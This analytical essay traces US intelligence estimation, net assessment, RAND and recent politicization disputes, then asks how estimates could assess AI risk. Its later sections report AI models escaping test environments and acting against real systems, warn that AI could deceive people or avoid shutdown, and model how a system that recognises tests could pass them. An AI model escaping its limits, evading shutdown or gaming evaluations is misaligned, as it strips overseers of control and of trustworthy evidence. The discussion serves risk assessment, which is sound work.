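The answer mattered because it affected which side could better afford a long competition. The United States was spending about 5 or 6 percent of its GNP on defense in the mid-1970s. If the Soviet Union was spending 6 to 8 percent, it could keep going indefinitely, and Washington had good reason to seek limits on both sides' weapons. If it was spending 25 percent while its growth slowed, a long competition favored the United States, and American programs that were expensive for the Soviets to counter became more attractive. Team B had taken the higher spending as a sign of Soviet determination, but Marshall also saw it as a weakness.

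The dispute mattered most before 1976, when the CIA's figure made the two countries' burdens look similar. After that, both sides agreed that the Soviet burden was at least twice the American one, so a policymaker who wanted to know which country was under more strain could have got the same answer from either side.

The opening of the Soviet Union did not settle how much of its economy had gone to the military. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev said that military spending took 18 percent of national income. The Soviet definition of national income left out most services, so his figure works out to roughly 13 percent of GNP, less than the CIA's estimate. The next year General Vladimir Lobov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, put the burden at a third of GNP or more. Soviet officials disagreed even more widely than the Americans had. Nobody in Moscow had reliable accounts either, because planners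 had set the prices of steel, electronics and labor without a market, and often set them lower for military factories.

The evidence on the size of the Soviet economy is better. The economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used figures put Soviet output in 1990 at about 34 percent of American output, far below the CIA's estimate. Marshall was therefore probably right that the CIA's burden figure was too low. His own figure is unproven because it depends on how much of the cost of allies and idle factories one counts as defense. Noel Firth and James Noren, two CIA veterans who published a history of the agency's estimates in 1998, defended its work on Soviet spending.

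Even a correct figure would not have been enough to predict whether or when the Soviet Union would collapse. By American government estimates, North Korea has spent more than a fifth of its output on its military for years, and its government is still in power.

### The revolution in military affairs

After the Cold War the office turned to changes in warfare. Soviet officers had been writing since the late 1970s that accurate long-range weapons, linked to sensors that could find targets quickly, might become nearly as effective as small nuclear weapons. Marshall had Krepinevich assess this idea. Krepinevich finished the assessment in July 1992, a year after American precision weapons helped defeat Iraq.

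Krepinevich argued that the Gulf War was only an early stage of the change, and that new technology would not be decisive until armed forces reorganized to use it. The usual comparison is with tanks in 1940, when France and Britain had at least as many as Germany, but the Germans had grouped theirs in armored divisions with radios and close air support. The United States was well ahead in 1992, but others could eventually use the same kinds of weapons to attack the overseas ports and airfields that American forces relied on. Wohlstetter's team had warned about much the same weakness forty years earlier.

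The idea spread quickly. Secretary of Defense William Perry had set up a steering group to coordinate the Pentagon's work on it by May 1994, when Marshall wrote the memo reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011).

Much of the diagnosis has held up. China has built a large force of accurate missiles that can reach American bases in the western Pacific, and Krepinevich (2025), in an essay for the Washington research institute CNAS, credits the office with early attention to China. But American forces spent most of the next two decades fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the ability to hit any visible target did not settle the outcome. An assessment of competition among advanced militaries was little help in those wars. The assessment also set no date by which the revolution should have arrived, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

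### What a diagnosis is worth without a forecast

Outsiders can't easily judge the office's record, because most of its assessments are secret. Much of the public evidence comes from people who worked there or admired Marshall, who tend to remember its successes. Senator Charles Grassley, the office's most persistent critic in Congress, complained that it had classified some of its work improperly, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases (2025).

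The office's influence is just as hard to trace. President Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977 and President Reagan revived it in 1981, but Reagan had campaigned on rebuilding American forces and had many other reasons to do so. The office's standing also depended on who was secretary of defense. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, while other secretaries had different priorities.

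A diagnosis can be useful when nobody can make a credible forecast. In 1976 no one had a sound basis for estimating the odds that the Soviet Union would break up within fifteen years. But officials could learn that the Soviet economy was under more strain than the American one and that the strain was growing, and they could learn which kinds of American spending would add to it. That was enough to help them choose between some policies, since a program that exploits a lasting weakness may be worth having whether the rival collapses, reforms or carries on.

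A diagnosis is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on insurance against a disaster, because the right amount depends partly on how likely the disaster is. McNamara faced this kind of decision with his extra missiles.

Diagnoses also contain forecasts, even if nobody writes them down. Anyone who said in 1976 that time favored the United States was assuming that Soviet growth would stay slow and that Soviet leaders would not cut military spending sharply. Marshall's office could have stated both assumptions as scorable forecasts, and bad scores would have given the secretary a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

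### The closure of March 2025

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to disestablish the office. His memo reassigned all its employees, canceled its contracts and called for a plan to rebuild it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised an office aligned with the department's strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

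The office had only about a dozen staff and roughly $20 million a year for research. That was about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's budget, which was around $850 billion at the time. Grassley, who had urged Hegseth to close the office, called it wasteful and ineffective in a statement quoted by The Independent.

Politics probably played a part as well. Since 2019 Grassley had been investigating the office's contracts with Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an informant in the FBI's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, concluded that politics had at least partly driven the closure and warned that the Pentagon would favor short-term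 priorities over the long competition with China.

Hegseth later restored the office but downgraded it, *The Washington Post* reported on October 24, 2025. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites that report, adds that the office's budget is smaller. But the Department of Defense's (2026) official list of senior posts, updated in August 2026, still shows the director's position as disestablished and includes no director after James Baker, who lost the job on the day of Hegseth's order. Both accounts could be true if the office returned without a director who advises the secretary personally, as Marshall and Baker did. Neither account gives the size of the office's current staff.

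## How the professions gained and lost authority

Pete Hegseth could close the Office of Net Assessment with a single memo, and its defenders had no record of accuracy to cite against him. Intelligence estimators and RAND's systems analysts had little more evidence that their work was accurate. Kent's office stopped comparing its estimates with events after about three years, most intelligence organizations still don't track their accuracy, and nobody ever fought the nuclear wars for which RAND designed bomber forces. Officials who trusted either profession must have had other reasons. In the introduction to Kent's essays, Donald Steury concludes that an estimate's credibility depended less on the quality of its analysis than on the general standing of the institution that produced it.

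The professions' authority came partly from access to secrets, a procedure that held rival agencies to one text, and a claim to scientific method. It also came from powerful patrons and a place in government close to decisions but outside the policy departments.

### Secrets, agreement and science

Secret information can be more useful than further reasoning. Satellite photographs corrected within months estimates that the agencies had argued about for years. But people are also impressed by secret information that has little to do with the question. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, later described warning Henry Kissinger about this in 1968, shortly before Kissinger became Nixon's national security advisor. He told Kissinger that people who receive very high clearances soon stop learning from anyone without them, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they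 know. In IARPA's forecasting tournament, volunteers without clearances did about as well as the analysts' classified prediction market, which gives some reason to take Ellsberg's warning seriously.

The NIE's single text gave it a different kind of authority, because officials couldn't easily pick the agency whose answer suited them. But agreement seems like confirmation even when everyone has made the same assumption, as the agencies did about Khrushchev.

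Agencies can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1967 CIA analysts thought the communist forces in South Vietnam were much larger than the roughly 300,000 that the American military command reported. They disagreed mainly over part-time village militia, whom the command wanted to leave out of the count. A higher total would have undercut the command's public claims of progress. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, settled largely on the military's terms, and the estimate of November 1967 described the militia without giving a number for them. Helms had final authority over the text, and the rules allowed but did not require him to print his analysts' figure over the military's dissent.

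Kent also hoped that intelligence would earn respect as a scholarly discipline. He proposed an institute, modeled on the one at Princeton, where experienced officers would write about the theory and history of their work. The CIA never founded it, and the agency's journal had to rely on busy analysts for articles. Steury thinks the profession never developed an explicit account of how it knew things, and he calls Kent's scale of probability words "charmingly useless". His description of the scale seems unfair, since ICD 203 now contains a similar one, but his broader criticism is reasonable.

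RAND had a stronger claim to be scientific because its staff could show their equations. But few readers could check them as Carl Kaysen did, so the rest had to judge the work by its reputation. By 1965 that reputation was strong enough for President Johnson to impose the Pentagon's budgeting system, PPBS, on agencies that had few analysts to run it.

### Kent and Gates on distance from policy

Kent wanted intelligence officers to stay out of policy, and he thought they couldn't compete with political allies or interest groups for influence. They could only make sure that no policymaker ignored their work for being inaccurate, incomplete or biased. If a policymaker still chose to listen to someone else, Kent wanted him to feel "thoroughly uncomfortable" about it.

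When analysts keep their distance from officials, the officials may stop reading their work. Kent's board recruited many members from Ivy League universities and felt like a faculty common room. In 1961 it moved with the CIA from Washington to Langley, across the Potomac. When critics called some estimates unnecessary or irrelevant, Kent replied that the recipient was not necessarily the best judge of that. Kissinger complained that he had to fight his way through "Talmudic" documents to find out what they meant, and he began producing intelligence reports within the National Security Council. Without White House support, the office could not defend itself, and William Colby abolished it in 1973.

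Robert Gates drew the opposite lesson from working on the National Security Council staff, where he had seen how little of the CIA's analysis affected decisions. When he took charge of that analysis in 1982, he told the analysts that too much of it was late or irrelevant. He argued that they had to work closely with policymakers to know what decisions were coming, what the government was trying to achieve, and what officials already knew.

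Working closely with policymakers is risky because analysts learn which answers are welcome. When President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to be director of central intelligence in 1991, several former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis to suit the Reagan administration. They included Harold Ford, the former NIC vice chairman who later wrote the history of estimates. A major example was a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II without properly weighing the case against it. Gates denied the charges, and the Senate confirmed him 64 to 31. The next year he created the post of ombudsman to hear analysts' complaints about political pressure.

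Steury observes that after 1973, charges of "politicization" replaced charges of irrelevance. Politicization is harder to notice, because analysts can tell when nobody reads their work, but a slanted paper may please everyone involved until events contradict it. Gates was persuasive about how to choose questions, and Kent was more persuasive about how to answer them. The 2007 estimate on Iran supports Gates, since it confused people partly by opening with the wrong finding for its readers. An agency can follow both men by letting policymakers help write the terms of reference and then keeping them away from the draft. Some risk remains, because a request can imply its answer, as the advisory board's request for Team B did in 1975.

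### RAND and the Air Force

RAND's original contract was for research on "intercontinental warfare, other than surface", which covered almost anything the Air Force might do. The Air Force paid for a general research program instead of buying each study separately, so RAND could decide how to spend much of the money. The Air Staff asked about the cost of airfields, but Albert Wohlstetter's team used that freedom to study whether the bombers would survive an attack. A contractor hired only to report on airfield costs would probably not have studied that question.

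But in those years RAND depended on the Air Force for most of its money, for secret data, and for an audience of officers who could act on the results. So its analysts could advise the Air Force on which bomber to buy or where to base it, but had less reason to ask whether the Navy's missile submarines could do the job instead. Such comparisons became routine only under Robert McNamara, who oversaw both services as Secretary of Defense. The Air Force then resented RAND's work for McNamara, because researchers it funded were helping an office that cut its programs.

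Congress could also be a difficult patron. In 1958 the RAND sociologist Paul Kecskemeti published *Strategic Surrender*, a study of how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Press reports led some senators to think the government was paying for plans for an American surrender, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid spending on such studies.

In 1971 Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had copied from RAND's files. The secretary of defense ordered the Air Force to take control of the classified documents at RAND. Henry Rowen, who had helped write the study of bomber bases and was by then RAND's president, soon left. The leak threatened RAND's access to classified material, which many of its analyses depended on, though it had no bearing on whether those analyses were correct.

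RAND survived partly because it had found other clients, including civilian agencies. Losing a sponsor does less harm to an organization that has several, though each sponsor may still prefer a particular answer. Kent's office didn't have this option because it could work only for the government.

### The dispute over politicization since 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was not coordinating the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had cited such coordination to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The assessment had gone through the usual process and recorded that FBI analysts partly disagreed. The government released a declassified version after a public records request.

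About a week later, in May, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the NIC's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. According to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*, her office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples, and said she aimed to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

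The administration argues that it is correcting an existing bias. The Washington Times (2026) reports that conservatives regard the January 2017 assessment of Russian election interference as an attempt to discredit Trump's victory. A CIA review released in 2025 partly supports that complaint. It criticized the rushed drafting and the unusual involvement of agency heads, and objected to the high confidence in one judgment, that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Trump win. But the review found the assessment as a whole defensible, and the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee had endorsed it in 2020.

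Anyone who accuses an analyst of politicization should be able to name a judgment that the evidence doesn't support. The CIA's reviewers named one in the 2017 assessment, but Gabbard's office named none when it dismissed Collins and Langan-Riekhof. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Venezuela assessment contributed to the firings.

The agencies' practice of agreeing on a single text has also weakened. Banco and Landay reported for Reuters in November 2026 that the CIA, the main author of the council's assessments, had stopped co-authoring them in 2025 during a feud with Gabbard's office. It kept sharing intelligence with the council but concentrated on its own assessments. Five current and former officials told the reporters that no council assessment had focused on the war in Iran. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that without real coordination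 "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

The agencies dispute this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in the director's office said the number of assessments had stayed close to its historical trend. Outsiders can't check this because most of the assessments are secret. In an updated version of the story, Banco and Landay quote an intelligence official who said the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months. Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Another official said her successor, Jay Clayton, who also leads the president's AI task force, recognizes the council's value.

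Clayton has fewer people to work with. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that the director's office had shrunk to little more than half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in January 2025. About 20 people had left the NIC or lost their posts there, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Supporters of the cuts, including some former intelligence officials, say the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended.

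A survey of analysts would be the best evidence of pressure on them, but the public has only a secondhand account of the one that exists. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that the CIA ombudsman's annual survey found significantly more employees worried about political influence on analysis since Trump's return. The survey was voluntary, and nobody has disclosed how many people answered. If a tenth of the staff are worried and they are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a quarter of the responses will express worry. This bias wouldn't cause a rise if it were the same every year, but it could if worried employees became more eager to respond.

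Himes has reviewed a separate survey, required by law, of staff across the intelligence agencies. He told Reuters that it showed staff beginning to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Himes is a partisan critic, but he will become chairman of the House committee in January 2027 and plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves. This will be hard to establish, because investigators can check a slanted paper against its sources but not a paper that an analyst decided not to write.

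### Writing the standards into law

ICD 203 is a directive from the director of national intelligence, so a director can rewrite or withdraw it. Section 603 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027, would put the directive's standards for all-source analysis into law, so a director could no longer abolish them alone. The congressional committees could also cite the statute when they thought an agency had ignored the standards.

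On August 5, 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the bill to the full Senate, where it went on the calendar to await a vote. The House Intelligence Committee had approved its own version in July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). The provision will become law only if both chambers pass the same text containing it and the president signs it. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Congress often adds intelligence bills to the annual defense act in December.

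Both parties could support section 603, since each accuses the other of breaking the standards the section would protect. But those standards apply to what analysts write, and the committee's summary of the section mentions no protection for the analysts themselves. A director who wants different conclusions can choose different analysts without breaking the standards. Gabbard could have dismissed Collins even if the Venezuela assessment had met all nine tradecraft standards.

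### Being right and being heeded

The September 1962 estimate on Cuba had nearly every source of authority, but it was wrong about the missiles. John McCone was right about them without a method that anyone could inspect, and as director he could act on his suspicion.

McCone's rank made people listen to him, and they would have listened just as much if he had been wrong. Access to the president or a patron's support likewise gives analysts influence whether or not they are right. Such backing affects accuracy only indirectly, by paying for research, opening files or protecting people who report bad news. A patron can also withdraw it, so the firings of 2025 could make future estimates worse even if they changed no existing ones.

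The other sources of authority can make a judgment more accurate under certain conditions. Secret information helps if it bears on the question and someone can check where it came from. Independence from the policy departments removes one motive for bias. Coordination helps if the participants bring different assumptions and can object without risking their jobs. A scientific method helps if a critic can repeat the work. Readers who see only the finished estimate often can't tell whether these conditions were met, so they may trust a judgment because of these features even when the features haven't made it more accurate.

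The agencies could measure how much coordination helps. While the CIA was writing its own assessments and the NIC was working largely without it, both probably made forecasts on some of the same subjects. Someone with access to both sets of forecasts could compare their Brier scores on the questions they share.

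## Using intelligence estimates to assess AI risk

No NIE on catastrophic AI risk is public, though a classified one may exist. The closest public document is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the NIC prepared with the other agencies and published in March.

The agencies gave AI a little over a page. They called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote mostly about its military uses and competition with China. They also wrote that humans must keep control of the machines and that engineers need to reduce the risks of autonomous AI before anyone deploys it widely. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 assessments. But the agencies wrote almost nothing about disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed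 at length in 2024.

A statement that humans must keep control is advice, not an estimate. The agencies gave no odds that people would lose control, didn't describe what that would look like, and recorded no disagreement about it. Yet in the same document they were willing to put a number on a distant threat they could count, forecasting that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

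### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has since asked for a broader report. On October 4, 2026, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred name for AI. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The 120 days had begun by October 16, when Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, so its own report should be due by about mid-February 2027.

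Four months is about as long as many NIEs take, but the people doing the work are policy officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump told them to make sure America keeps its lead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

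Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He also issues every NIE under his own authority. If the NIC concluded that current law could not make companies keep control of their systems, he would have to issue a judgment that his own task force's approach was inadequate.

He might do it, but analysts could also decide for themselves that he would rather not hear it. After al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole in October 2000, CIA analysts stopped distributing written reports on who was responsible because they presumed the government didn't want such reports to circulate, according to the House Intelligence Committee's review of the 9/11 Commission's work. After the dismissals of 2025, analysts have more reason to make such guesses than they did in 2000.

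Clayton's double role also has an advantage in that few people know more than he does about the government's coming decisions on AI. He could help write the terms of reference for an estimate and then leave the draft to the NIC. The agencies could record their dissents, and Congress could receive the text when the task force does.

### A failure of imagination

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (August 31, 2026) includes a warning about AI from Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The 9/11 Commission had blamed the attacks partly on a "failure of imagination", since officials couldn't take seriously a threat that fit no existing category or connect information scattered among institutions. Buchanan told the committee that AI presents a similar challenge because it is advancing faster than institutions are adapting. In a statement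 published by the committee, its chairman, Rick Crawford, also listed AI among the forms the next strategic attack might take.

The committee's own recommendation on AI is narrower. Its members worry mainly that terrorists could use AI models to help build biological or other weapons, and they want the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In their 20 recommendations, they do not ask for an estimate of whether people could lose control of AI systems.

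Buchanan is right about scattered information, but a lack of imagination is a weaker explanation for the government's position on loss of control. Researchers have described loss-of-control disasters in detail for years. The estimators in September 1962 also imagined missiles in Cuba but misjudged how likely they were. An official who has read a dozen AI scenarios still needs someone to judge which ones deserve money and attention.

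### A survey of national security professionals

The best public evidence of what people in this field believe comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 16 percent named intelligence.

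Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, nearly as wide a range as Kent found when he asked his colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility".

Like Kent's colleagues, the respondents may have interpreted the same words differently. An AI agent that breaks out of a test for an afternoon is operating outside human control, and so is one that nobody can ever shut down. Only a quarter of respondents thought AI had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2050. So well over half must have thought that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of escaping control but less than a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe.

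Events soon showed how much the definition matters. On July 21, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken out of its limits during a test and acted against real systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own within about two weeks. The event had already happened on the loosest reading of the question, but these incidents didn't come close to meeting the strictest one.

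The sample also limits the survey's conclusions. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors recruited people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and they acknowledge that people who already worry about AI may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Of 350 people invited, 239 did not complete the survey. Among those who did, 87 percent put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more. That share would fall to about 28 percent if everyone who didn't complete the survey had answered below 10 percent, and rise to 96 percent if they had all answered 10 percent or more. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't show where.

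Among people who answered both questions, 61 percent estimated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure would include anyone whose two answers were equal, such as someone who estimated the risk at 1 percent and was willing to accept 1 percent.

Even a perfect survey would leave open how to report its results. ICD 203's term for a 33 percent chance is "unlikely", which sounds reassuring for a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI. The period an estimate covers matters even more. If the risk were the same every year, 33 percent over ten years would be about 4 percent a year, which is "almost no chance" in ICD 203's terms. The agencies' annual assessment mainly covers threats in the coming year, so analysts could agree completely with the median respondent and still have good reason to leave out loss of control.

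### What an estimate on AI could contain

An NIE can look ahead five or ten years, so it suits assessing AI risk better than an annual assessment does. Several groups have proposed things that such an estimate would need.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists options from a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. The federation wants the government to define warning signs by what AI systems can do, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods. It also proposes independent government testing, arrangements for companies to share information about incidents, and war games that include losing control of AI. A central office would combine intelligence, planning and policy analysis.

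In the survey's foreword, Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also call for much more testing capacity inside and outside government. They borrow Andrew Marshall's advice to look for lasting asymmetries instead of matching a competitor's every move. The House committee wants agencies to turn first to public and commercially available information. It also repeats the 9/11 Commission's advice to use red teams, which argue from an opponent's point of view, and to list signs of a coming attack.

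These proposals would produce better evidence, but someone would still have to turn it into an overall judgment. An estimate's drafters could state that judgment as a specific forecast, such as "It is unlikely (25 percent) that, before the end of 2028, an AI system will run for 30 days on computers from which its developer cannot remove it." They would add, in a separate sentence, that they had low confidence in it because nobody had seen a comparable case. If they wrote only that AI systems "could escape human control", all the agencies could sign the sentence, whatever they believed about the risk.

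An agency that put the figure at 60 percent would have to dissent. If it named the evidence it interpreted differently, perhaps the incidents of July 2026, readers would learn why it disagreed. The opening judgment would have to include the definition, which the 2007 estimate on Iran put in a footnote. Anyone could check the forecast at the end of 2028, provided the developer had noticed and reported any escape.

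Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors ask whether the timing of those incidents was a coincidence or several companies' models had crossed the same threshold of ability at about the same time. Two rival teams could each argue for one answer and forecast how many similar incidents would follow in the next six months. Someone with no stake in the result would have to choose both teams, which didn't happen with Team B.

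The teams would need to avoid mistaking an increase in reports for an increase in incidents. The Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents, so reports may increase even if the models behave as before. American analysts made this kind of mistake with the tanker trucks in Iraq. A better measure than the total number of reports would be the number of incidents per thousand tests or per million hours that AI agents work.

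An estimate could easily be out of date by the time it is finished, because a new model might change the answer before the agency chiefs meet. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in American defenses against AI threats. The NIC could publish a full estimate once a year and a page of revised probabilities after each important release or incident.

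### Evidence held by the companies

Cold War estimators had to look for Soviet missiles from far away. Anyone estimating AI risk has several kinds of evidence much closer to hand, but AI developers hold most of it.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | How an agency could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of what a model can do | The developer | Repeat the tests on the same model |
| Incidents | The developer and sometimes a victim | Compare both sides' computer records |
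| Safeguards and use inside the company | The developer | Inspect the company and interview its staff |
| Computing power | Developers, chip makers and cloud companies | Compare sales, electricity use and satellite images |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check from outside, because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. But measuring it only partly answers the question, as counting missile launchers did in the 1960s. An analyst who knows how many chips a company has still doesn't know what its models can do or whether its safeguards work.

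Developers have an interest in how their own tests and incidents look. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors observe that three of the incident reports from the summer of 2026 varied in detail and rigor, and they want to know what instructions the models had received. Without those instructions, a reader can't tell whether a model ignored its limits or the testers described those limits badly. A company's report, a newspaper article about it and a briefing to Congress may all rest on the company's own account, so an analyst should not count them as three independent sources.

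Independent testing would help, but an AI system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. Participants at the federation's meeting warned that AI systems could deceive people or avoid shutdown if this helped them achieve their goals. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test, and a dangerous one passes 30 percent of the time. Three independent passes would then favor the model being safe by 37 to 1. But if there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous model can recognize these tests and will pass every one, three passes would favor safety by only about 4.5 to 1, and no number of further passes could raise that above 5 to 1. To learn more, the agency would need another kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

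The government's access to unreleased models is also limited. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. That is enough time to run tests, but less than Kent's office spent on an average estimate. The arrangement may not be entirely voluntary. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

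The assessments from this access are classified, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy may be justified when a test shows how to use a model to attack computers, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests or finding mistakes in them.

Intelligence agencies also need good relations with the companies they would be judging. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told the House committee in July that the agencies should do more to protect AI companies from foreign espionage. Such protection is useful, but an agency that relies on a company to report break-ins may hesitate to describe that company as careless. The companies could contribute in writing to an estimate, as the armed services did in Kent's day,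 but they should have no power over its conclusions.

### A mainly foreign mandate

American intelligence agencies exist mainly to study other countries. They can reasonably estimate how fast Chinese AI is advancing, and Chinese models can be dangerous too. The survey cites a report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment. But the strongest public models come from American companies, so an estimate limited to foreign AI would leave out much of the danger.

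Section 609 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill, would narrow the agencies' mandate further. There are good reasons to restrict what spy agencies do at home, as the House committee stresses throughout its recommendations. An estimate of American AI systems would therefore need contributions from civilian departments with legal authority over the companies, and rules on what the intelligence agencies could see.

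The Federation of American Scientists would model its proposed central office partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress set up after the September 11 attacks to combine intelligence on terrorism. Such an office can help, but analysts may still fail to connect the information they have. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on a plane approaching Detroit. Analysts at the center and the CIA already had access to information about him but had not connected it.

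The law also excludes purely domestic terrorism from the center's analysis. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the House committee that this boundary had become "a dangerous anachronism". A similar boundary would hamper an AI office more. The counterterrorism center can still study foreign groups that threaten the United States, but an AI office could not properly examine an American company whose model escaped from an American data center.

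The House committee suggests an exercise that could help analysts deal with this divide. Agencies would ask how their assessment would change if the same reports concerned a different country. Analysts could take an American company's account of an incident, replace the company's name with Moonshot's, and ask whether they would still accept the explanation. If they would be more suspicious of the Chinese company, they would need to say what evidence justified the difference.

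### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a public assessment published in February, without any spy agency. More than 100 experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organizations commented on drafts, but the writers decided what went in. They reviewed the scientific evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them, and they didn't recommend particular policies.

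This arrangement resembles an NIE in that one chair is responsible for a single text, governments comment without controlling it, and the authors leave policy choices to others. The text has a clear advantage over an NIE because anyone can read it and follow its references. Its subject is also not limited by national borders, so the writers can examine both American and Chinese systems.

The writers handle disagreement differently, describing the range of expert opinion in the main text. They explain that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others take it very seriously. They don't give odds, and named members of the panel don't attach dissents. A reader learns that the experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or which evidence divides them. Governments from dozens of countries would probably find it hard to agree on a number, and Kent's colleagues often resisted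 numbers even within a single office.

An American estimate could start from that public review and add what the review's writers can't see, such as the results of government tests and intelligence on foreign laboratories. The NIC could then publish its key judgments with probabilities and dissents, while keeping the sources secret. Bengio's group could compare those judgments with the open literature and point out any that the published evidence contradicts.

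## Quantitative AI risk models and the experience of systems analysis

Someone who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may still have views about the events that would lead to one, such as a developer missing a dangerous ability in its tests. The International AI Safety Report gives no odds of losing control of AI, but some researchers try to calculate such odds by estimating the probability of each event separately and combining the results.

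In a probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power station, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor's core, estimate the chance of each failure, and multiply the chances along each sequence. The US government published the first large study of this kind in 1975. A review group concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its overall risk estimate. But the study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

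### From hazards to a report card

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned the method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through six steps:

1. They pick one feature from a list with four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect.
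2. They imagine that feature at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. The harm may come from something the system does well, such as planning a cyberattack, or from its mistakes.
3. They write a scenario as a chain of events, working forward from the feature or backward from the harm.
4. They rate its severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, by deaths, economic damage and environmental damage.
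5. They choose a band of odds for the scenario, because nobody has the records needed for an exact probability.
6. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. The workbook then combines all the scenarios into a report card.

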